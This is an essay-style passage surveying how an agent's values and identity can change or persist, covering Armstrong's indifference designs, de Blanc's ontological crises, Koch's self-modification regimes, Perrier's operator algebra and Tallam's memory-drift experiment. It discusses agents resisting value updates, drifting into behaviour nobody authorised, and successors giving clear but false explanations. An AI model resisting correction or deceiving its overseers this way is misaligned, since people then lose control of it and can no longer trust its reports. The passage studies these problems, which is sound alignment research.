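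The condition still has a loophole. Suppose the agent doesn't yet know which item it can make three of, and expects the programmers to say that the right one is whichever is harder to make. Hearing this would leave the odds between cakes and deaths at 50–50 but lower what the agent expects to achieve from 1.5 to 1, so it would rather not hear it. Armstrong therefore also requires the condition to hold given any further fact, and admits that it isn't clear how to build such an agent.

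Armstrong also offers a simpler design, with the same kind of balancing reward as Holtman's safety layer. An agent that expects 6 from keeping its present utility function and 2 from the new one receives an extra 4 when it changes, so it has no reason to cause or prevent the change. But it also has no reason to protect the mechanism that updates its values, and it would give up anything it will value later for a tiny gain now. Even if the design works, the result depends on the people who supply the new values. Armstrong says that getting the agent to converge on values that are good for humans is a much bigger part of the problem.

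### Whether coherence is enough

Richard Brandt objected to reflective equilibrium on the grounds that our confidence in a moral belief is no reason to think it credible. If our initial judgements have no credibility, making them consistent may produce only a consistent fiction. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath sharpen the objection by imagining someone who sincerely judges, while calm and well informed, that morality requires killing people at random. Nothing in the usual method excludes this judgement. The counter-inductivist, who trusts her method because it has always failed, is similarly consistent.

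Coherentists reply that if each belief needs support from another, the chain either goes on forever, stops at beliefs that need no support, or leads back to beliefs that support one another. They accept mutual support, and argue that it provides some justification when the system of beliefs is wide enough. A person who has considered rival principles and the best arguments against their own view is usually more credible than someone whose opinions are few and contradictory. To exclude bad judgements before we began, we would need a moral standard that had not itself gone through the process.

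The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the believer in random killing with a scientist whose unshakeable commitment to creationism leads to unreasonable findings. This is a reasonable defence of reflective equilibrium, but it means accepting that someone can follow the method and still end up with unreasonable views. T. M. Scanlon, who defends the method, accepts this and says that when someone carefully reaches a different equilibrium from ours, we should find where our reasoning diverged and ask who made the better decision. Comparing the decisions can expose a mistake that neither person would have found by checking their own values for consistency.

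Norman Daniels rules out one kind of circular support by requiring the background theories behind a moral principle to rest on different judgements from those that support the principle itself. Suppose you judge that nobody should be very badly off, and adopt that as a principle. You then claim extra support from two theories: nobody should be badly off except through their own choices, and nobody is responsible for their choices. If your only reason to accept the second theory is your original judgement, the theories add nothing to it. The squaring rule fails Daniels's test because the only support either value ever receives is the weight it already has. A person who starts at 0.55 and ends near 1 has become almost certain without finding any new reason to value freedom.

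## Changing the standard of evaluation itself

Someone who values both freedom and the preservation of cultures, but after reflection values only freedom, has kept part of their framework. Whether the framework survived depends on what had to stay the same. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) defines an agent's identity as whatever stays the same about the agent over time, which depends on the level of abstraction at which we describe it. For a framework, the obvious levels are its code, its behaviour and its utility function, and whether it counts as having survived often depends on which of these we choose.

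### Three tests of survival

A test based on utility functions has to allow for rescaling. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding a constant to the total, doesn't change any of an agent's choices, but squaring the utilities can. Suppose an agent's utility is the number of paintings it has. It prefers 10 paintings for certain to an even chance of 15 or none, because the gamble's expected utility is only 7.5. If the utilities are squared, the gamble is worth 112.5 and the certain option 100, so the agent gambles.

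Here is how the three tests judge some changes to such an agent:

| Change | Same code? | Same behaviour? | Same utility function, up to rescaling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It deletes a comment | Yes to a reader, no to a string comparison | Yes | Yes |
| It stops valuing paintings and values following its old policy | No | Yes | No |
| It gets a faster planner and finds better ways to save paintings | No | No | Yes |
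| It runs the same code in Python 3 instead of Python 2 | Yes | No | No |

The last row works because `3/2` is 1 in Python 2 and 1.5 in Python 3. If the agent's utility is the number of paintings divided by 2, the agent is indifferent between two and three paintings in Python 2 but prefers three in Python 3. The survival agent's test for identical code would not detect this change.

The utility test also misses some differences between frameworks. Two agents can both want only money, while one takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and the other takes one. They have the same utility function but different decision rules, so their frameworks differ. The right test probably depends on why someone is asking. Someone who wants paintings saved has reason to care about the agent's utility function, while its behaviour should concern anyone who relies on its habits.

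Engineers who build long-lived AI assistants face a practical version of this choice. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) proposes that an assistant can switch to a different language model and server and remain the same agent, provided that its identity, memory and executable code continue and someone authorised to do so approves the successor. A new model might change the assistant's behaviour, so the assistant could fail the second test and still count as the same agent. The proposal includes the agent's lineage because, if someone copies an assistant, both copies pass all three tests, and we can't use the tests to identify the original.

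### When the old goal no longer fits the world

A utility function can also stop working without changing. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent that has learned classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic or clearly defined objects, its goal may refer to nothing in the new model. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*, where an ontology is the agent's model of what the world contains. AIXI avoids the problem because its goal concerns only its own inputs, which do not change when its model does. But de Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because a reward signal is only a proxy for what the designers want to happen in the world.

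The alternative is to translate the old utility function. De Blanc looks for a map φ that takes each state $s$ of the new model to a probability distribution over states $s'$ of the old one. The new utility function is then

$$U_1(s) = \sum_{s'} \varphi(s' \mid s)\, U_0(s').$$

To choose φ, de Blanc also looks for a map in the other direction and asks how well each model can simulate the other. One can translate a state from the new model into the old one, predict an action's effect there, and translate the result back. The translated result should be as close as possible to what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also predict similar observations.

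In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right and can see whether it is at either end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places. De Blanc's program started from random maps between the old and new corridors, improved them step by step, and reached several different answers. The best of ten runs matched each new end with the corresponding old end, the new second place with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It matched the new middle place with the old second and third places, with probability about one half each. The right-hand end therefore keeps its utility of 1, and every other place gets 0.

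This seems right, but the old goal is also compatible with other translations. "At the right-hand end" and "three steps from the left-hand end" were the same place in the four-place model but are different places in the five-place model, and the old utility function doesn't settle which one the agent wanted. De Blanc's method picks the end because the agent can see it. If the goal had been to stand in the second place, the translation would also give the middle place a utility of about 0.5, although the original goal did not allow for partial success. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc, and it is too slow for large models.

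Some concepts are easier to carry over. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two models that make the same predictions about a set of observations but explain them with different hidden quantities. In both models, the hidden quantity accounts for everything the observations have in common. They prove that one model's hidden quantity is guaranteed to be recoverable from any other such model if and only if each observation alone is also enough to determine it.

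Temperature is their example. In a gas at equilibrium, you can work out the temperature from any large chunk, and once you know it, observing one chunk doesn't help you predict another far away. The "only if" part of the theorem holds because a rival model could use the full state of a single chunk as its hidden quantity, so the temperature must be recoverable from each chunk alone. De Blanc's agent could therefore expect to find something very like temperature in its new physics. The theorem doesn't help with the corridor, because the two models there give different numbers of steps for walking from one end to the other.

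Even a perfect translation doesn't determine whether the agent should go on caring. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* imagines people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could go on valuing warmth as that motion, or decide that there is no real heat and stop caring. The entry recommends keeping the value by default, but acknowledges that both outcomes are reflectively consistent, so the people can't choose between them on grounds of coherence. The choice is harder if they used one word for the heat of a fire and the heat of chilli peppers, because they may then have to decide which of the two they valued.

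An agent that values its own persistence has a special difficulty here. In *ontological crisis in humans*, Wei Dai points out that a person can be selfish just by giving special treatment to whatever their model of the world labels "SELF". A model that describes the world as particles has no such label, so an agent using it would need a detailed description of itself before it could be selfish. Dai also suggests there may be no principled way to translate human values at all, because evolution put our everyday models together without a plan.

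Demski's *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* suggests a way to avoid some of this. An agent could value events such as "the painting is safe" directly, without deriving their value from a complete physical description of the world. The values only have to be consistent with each other. If "the painting is in the gallery" is worth 10, "the painting is in the vault" is worth 6, and the two are equally likely, then "the painting is in the gallery or the vault" must be worth 8. A reviewer of the essay agrees that the problem is real but sees only a hint of a solution, since Demski doesn't specify what language describes the events or how their values should change as the agent learns.

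### Rules, mechanisms and criteria

A translated goal is at least meant to be the old goal in new terms. An agent might instead replace the standard itself. Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, separates three things that such an agent could change. Rules govern what it does, mechanisms change the rules, and criteria determine which changes it keeps. In machine learning, for example, a network's weights act as rules, the optimiser is a mechanism, and the loss function is a criterion. Koch then distinguishes four regimes by the deepest thing that changes:

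| Regime | What changes | Koch's example | A gallery robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Nothing | A reflex, over a short period | Dusts frames by a set routine |
| Local | A low-level rule | Learning to associate two events | Learns which cloth works best |
| Structural | A control rule or a mechanism | Switching to a new rule for sorting cards | Starts running trials to choose its methods |
| Evaluative | A criterion | An experience that transforms a person's preferences | Stops judging itself by paintings preserved and goes by visitors |

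A system can make any of these changes without representing what it is changing. Whether it changes *itself* depends on where we draw its boundary. When engineers retrain a language model, the model doesn't modify itself, but the model and the training process together might. Koch warns that drawing a wider boundary gives us a different system to analyse and adds no ability to the original one. This matters for the persistence criterion because an outside standard can look like an agent's own if we count the designers as part of the agent. Koch knows of no uncontroversial case in which a current AI system revises its own criterion, and classes the Darwin Gödel Machine as structural because its selection criteria come from outside.

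The evaluative regime leads to what Koch calls the *evaluative lock*. Suppose the gallery robot will preserve 10 paintings and attract 400 visitors if it keeps its old criterion, or preserve 8 paintings and attract 900 visitors if it switches. The switch is a mistake if judged by paintings but an improvement if judged by visitors. If the robot uses a further criterion that gives one point per painting and one per hundred visitors, switching wins by 17 points to 14. But with one point per thousand visitors, switching loses by 8.9 to 10.4, so the robot has to state which weights it is using and why. If the robot approves the switch using its old criterion, that criterion still governs the evaluation; if it uses something else, we need to know what that is.

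Koch claims only that the criterion a system judges by must stay fixed during each judgement, a condition called *local evaluative closure*. The criterion can change between judgements. The robot could use the points system to assess visitor numbers on Monday and visitor numbers to assess the points system on Tuesday. If each standard passes when judged by the other, the robot has a stable pair of standards with no support from outside the pair.

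The lock is close to a tautology, since a judgement with a definite result has to use some standard. It still counters the claim that an agent chose entirely new values by no standard. But it applies only to changes that someone judges, and criteria can also change without being judged. Koch accepts that surroundings can alter a person's criteria without an explicit decision. Armstrong's agent with the balancing reward is another case, because its old criterion gives it no reason to seek or resist the change to its values.

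### An algebra of updating and labelling

Koch asks which features must stay constant for a system to remain the same system after its criteria change, and leaves the question open. Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, argues that a system capable of changing everything about itself has no unconditional identity. Perrier represents the system's state as a vector and applies three linear operators to it. The operator $U$ updates the state, $D$ tells its parts apart by multiplying each by its own label, and $R$ produces the system's representation of itself. The argument depends on whether the order of two operators matters, which their commutator measures:

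$$[U, D] = UD - DU.$$

Here $UD$ means applying $D$ first and then $U$. If the order makes no difference, the commutator is zero and the operators *commute*.

Suppose a system puts a weight of 3 on paintings, which have label 1, and a weight of 5 on sales, which have label 2. The labelling $D$ multiplies each weight by its label, and the update $U$ swaps the weights. Labelling (3, 5) gives (3, 10), and swapping then gives (10, 3). Swapping first gives (5, 3), and labelling then gives (5, 6). The results differ, so $U$ and $D$ don't commute. The update preserves the sum of the weights, which stays at 8, but not the labelling, because the weight that had label 1 now has label 2.

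Perrier's *propagation theorem* extends this to the system's picture of itself. Suppose that $R$ is built by adding and multiplying copies of $D$ and operators that commute with $U$. Then

$$[U, R] = \sum_j A_j\, [U, D]\, B_j$$

for some operators $A_j$ and $B_j$. The proof repeatedly applies a product rule, $[U, XY] = [U, X]\,Y + X\,[U, Y]$. So if the update disturbs the labelling, it also disturbs any self-representation built from the labels, unless the terms happen to cancel.

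In the two-part system, $R = D^2$ gives $[U, R] = 3[U, D]$, so the disturbance carries over to $R$. But $R = D^2 - 3D$ commutes with the swap because, with labels 1 and 2, it multiplies both parts by −2. This self-representation survives because it does not distinguish the two parts.

Perrier represents identity with a projector $Π$, an operator that picks out the aspect of the state that makes the system count as the same. In a corollary of the theorem's setting, Perrier states that if $U$ and $D$ don't commute, a projector that commutes with both must also commute with $[U, D]$. Any operator that commutes with $U$ and $D$ automatically commutes with $UD$, $DU$ and their difference, $[U, D]$, so the corollary adds no further restriction, although Perrier presents it as one.

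For the two-part system, the conclusion about identity is correct. The projector that replaces both weights with their average preserves their sum, and it commutes with the swap but not with the labelling. The only projectors that commute with both the swap and the labelling keep everything or nothing, and Perrier excludes those as trivial.

The conclusion fails for a slightly larger system that also has parts 3 and 4, where the update swaps those two as well and $R = D$. The update moves every part, so the system meets Perrier's formal conditions for *class A*, the class of strongly self-modifying systems. Yet the projector that keeps parts 1 and 2 and discards the others commutes with all three operators, so the system has an unconditional identity by Perrier's own definition. Perrier's informal description of strong self-modification rules out such projectors, but relying on it assumes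 what the argument was supposed to show.

### The comparison with the liar

Perrier calls class A systems "the liar writ large", after the sentence "This sentence is false". Perrier uses an operator $T$ to stand for the word "this" and a projector $\Pi_L$ to pick out the sentence. If the two commute and "this" has its intended meaning, $T$ leads back to the sentence itself, which is then true exactly when it is false. Perrier argues that context normally keeps a phrase distinct from what it refers to, and that a class A system loses the equivalent protection when its updates disturb $D$.

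The comparison is doubtful because the liar's problem arises when two operators commute, while class A systems have operators that don't. Perrier tries to connect them by arguing that an unstable $D$ can no longer separate the self-representation from what it represents, but the algebra doesn't show that the two then coincide. Self-reference also isn't enough for a paradox, since "This sentence has five words" refers to itself and is true. In the two-part system, (10, 3) is the old description after an update and (5, 6) is a new description of the updated state. These descriptions differ but don't contradict each other.

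It is also unclear what the algebra has to do with agents. In this model, only the state changes, while $D$ stays fixed. A robot that walks from room 1 to room 2 performs an update that doesn't commute with labelling the rooms, but nobody would say this threatens its identity. A system could also update its labels along with its parts. After the swap, it could give label 2 to the first position and label 1 to the second, so each weight would keep its earlier label.

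The propagation theorem is valid and supports a modest practical lesson: a system that rearranges its parts should check any self-description that relies on the old arrangement. The larger claim about identity comes from Perrier's assumption, made before introducing any algebra, that there is no definite object to modify without some preserved structure. Perrier then defines identity as a preserved projector, so a system without one lacks identity by definition.

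The assumption is open to question. Suppose an agent's framework has ten values, and the agent replaces one of the original values each year. After ten years none of the original values is left, though each year's framework shares nine values with the previous year's. The framework has survived if identity requires only an unbroken chain of similar versions, but not if it requires something that lasts throughout. We usually accept such chains for organisms, but we can't use a theorem about commutators to decide whether to accept them for frameworks.

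### A series of steps that each version approves

If a chain of approvals is enough, an agent could approve of every change and still end up with a framework it would have rejected at the start. Scott Alexander's example in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* is a Gandhi who would refuse any sum to become a murderer. Someone offers him $1 million to take a pill that makes him 1% less reluctant to murder, and then repeats the offer. He would accept falling to 95% of his original reluctance. But at 95% he is a slightly different person, who would accept 90%. If each version of him accepts another 5-point drop, he can eventually become a murderer.

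The outcome depends on how far ahead each Gandhi looks. If each one plans to stop after five more pills and doesn't foresee that he will change his mind, Gandhi ends up taking all 100. If the first Gandhi knows that his later selves will reason this way and can't stop them, he refuses even the first pill. Alexander's remedy is to commit in advance, for example by giving his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes more than five pills. Gandhi then gets $5 million and stays at 95%.

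Suppose instead that every Gandhi correctly predicts all later choices and accepts a pill only if he will end up no more than 5 points lower. A Gandhi at 5% would keep taking pills until he reached zero. A Gandhi at 6% would refuse, because one more pill would lead to a drop of 6 points. Those between 7% and 11% would continue to 6% and stop, so a Gandhi at 12% would refuse too. Every multiple of 6 is a stopping point, and the original Gandhi takes four pills and stays at 96%. A series of approvals is therefore not enough to produce stepwise drift to a terrible end. In this example, agents must also misjudge what their successors will approve, and the theorem about realistic agents assumes that they don't.

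Real systems will often misjudge this. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) warns that AI agents with lasting memories may drift, through updates that each look reasonable, into behaviour that nobody authorised. Tallam edited a language model agent's description of itself to make the agent more decisive, let it build up memories, and then restored the original description. A second model scored how strongly the agent's answers to five risky tasks showed the decisive style. The score rose from 2.0 to 7.0 after the edit and fell only to 5.4 after the original description was restored, so 68% of the shift remained.

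Someone who compared only the two descriptions would have concluded that the old agent was back. But the experiment was very small, and the memories recorded users who rewarded speed and confidence, so the agent may have been giving people what they had asked for. The agent also didn't approve each change, since Tallam made the edit. The result is better evidence that drift can be hard to reverse than that self-approval causes drift.

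One could try to prevent drift by having a stored copy of the first version judge every later one, but the copy's concepts would never change. *The Specification Trap* (2025) describes a system that learns to value transparency, meaning clear explanations of its reasoning. Once systems can invent convincing explanations, a clear explanation is not necessarily an honest one. The stored copy has no concept that separates the two, so it could approve a successor whose explanations are clear but false.
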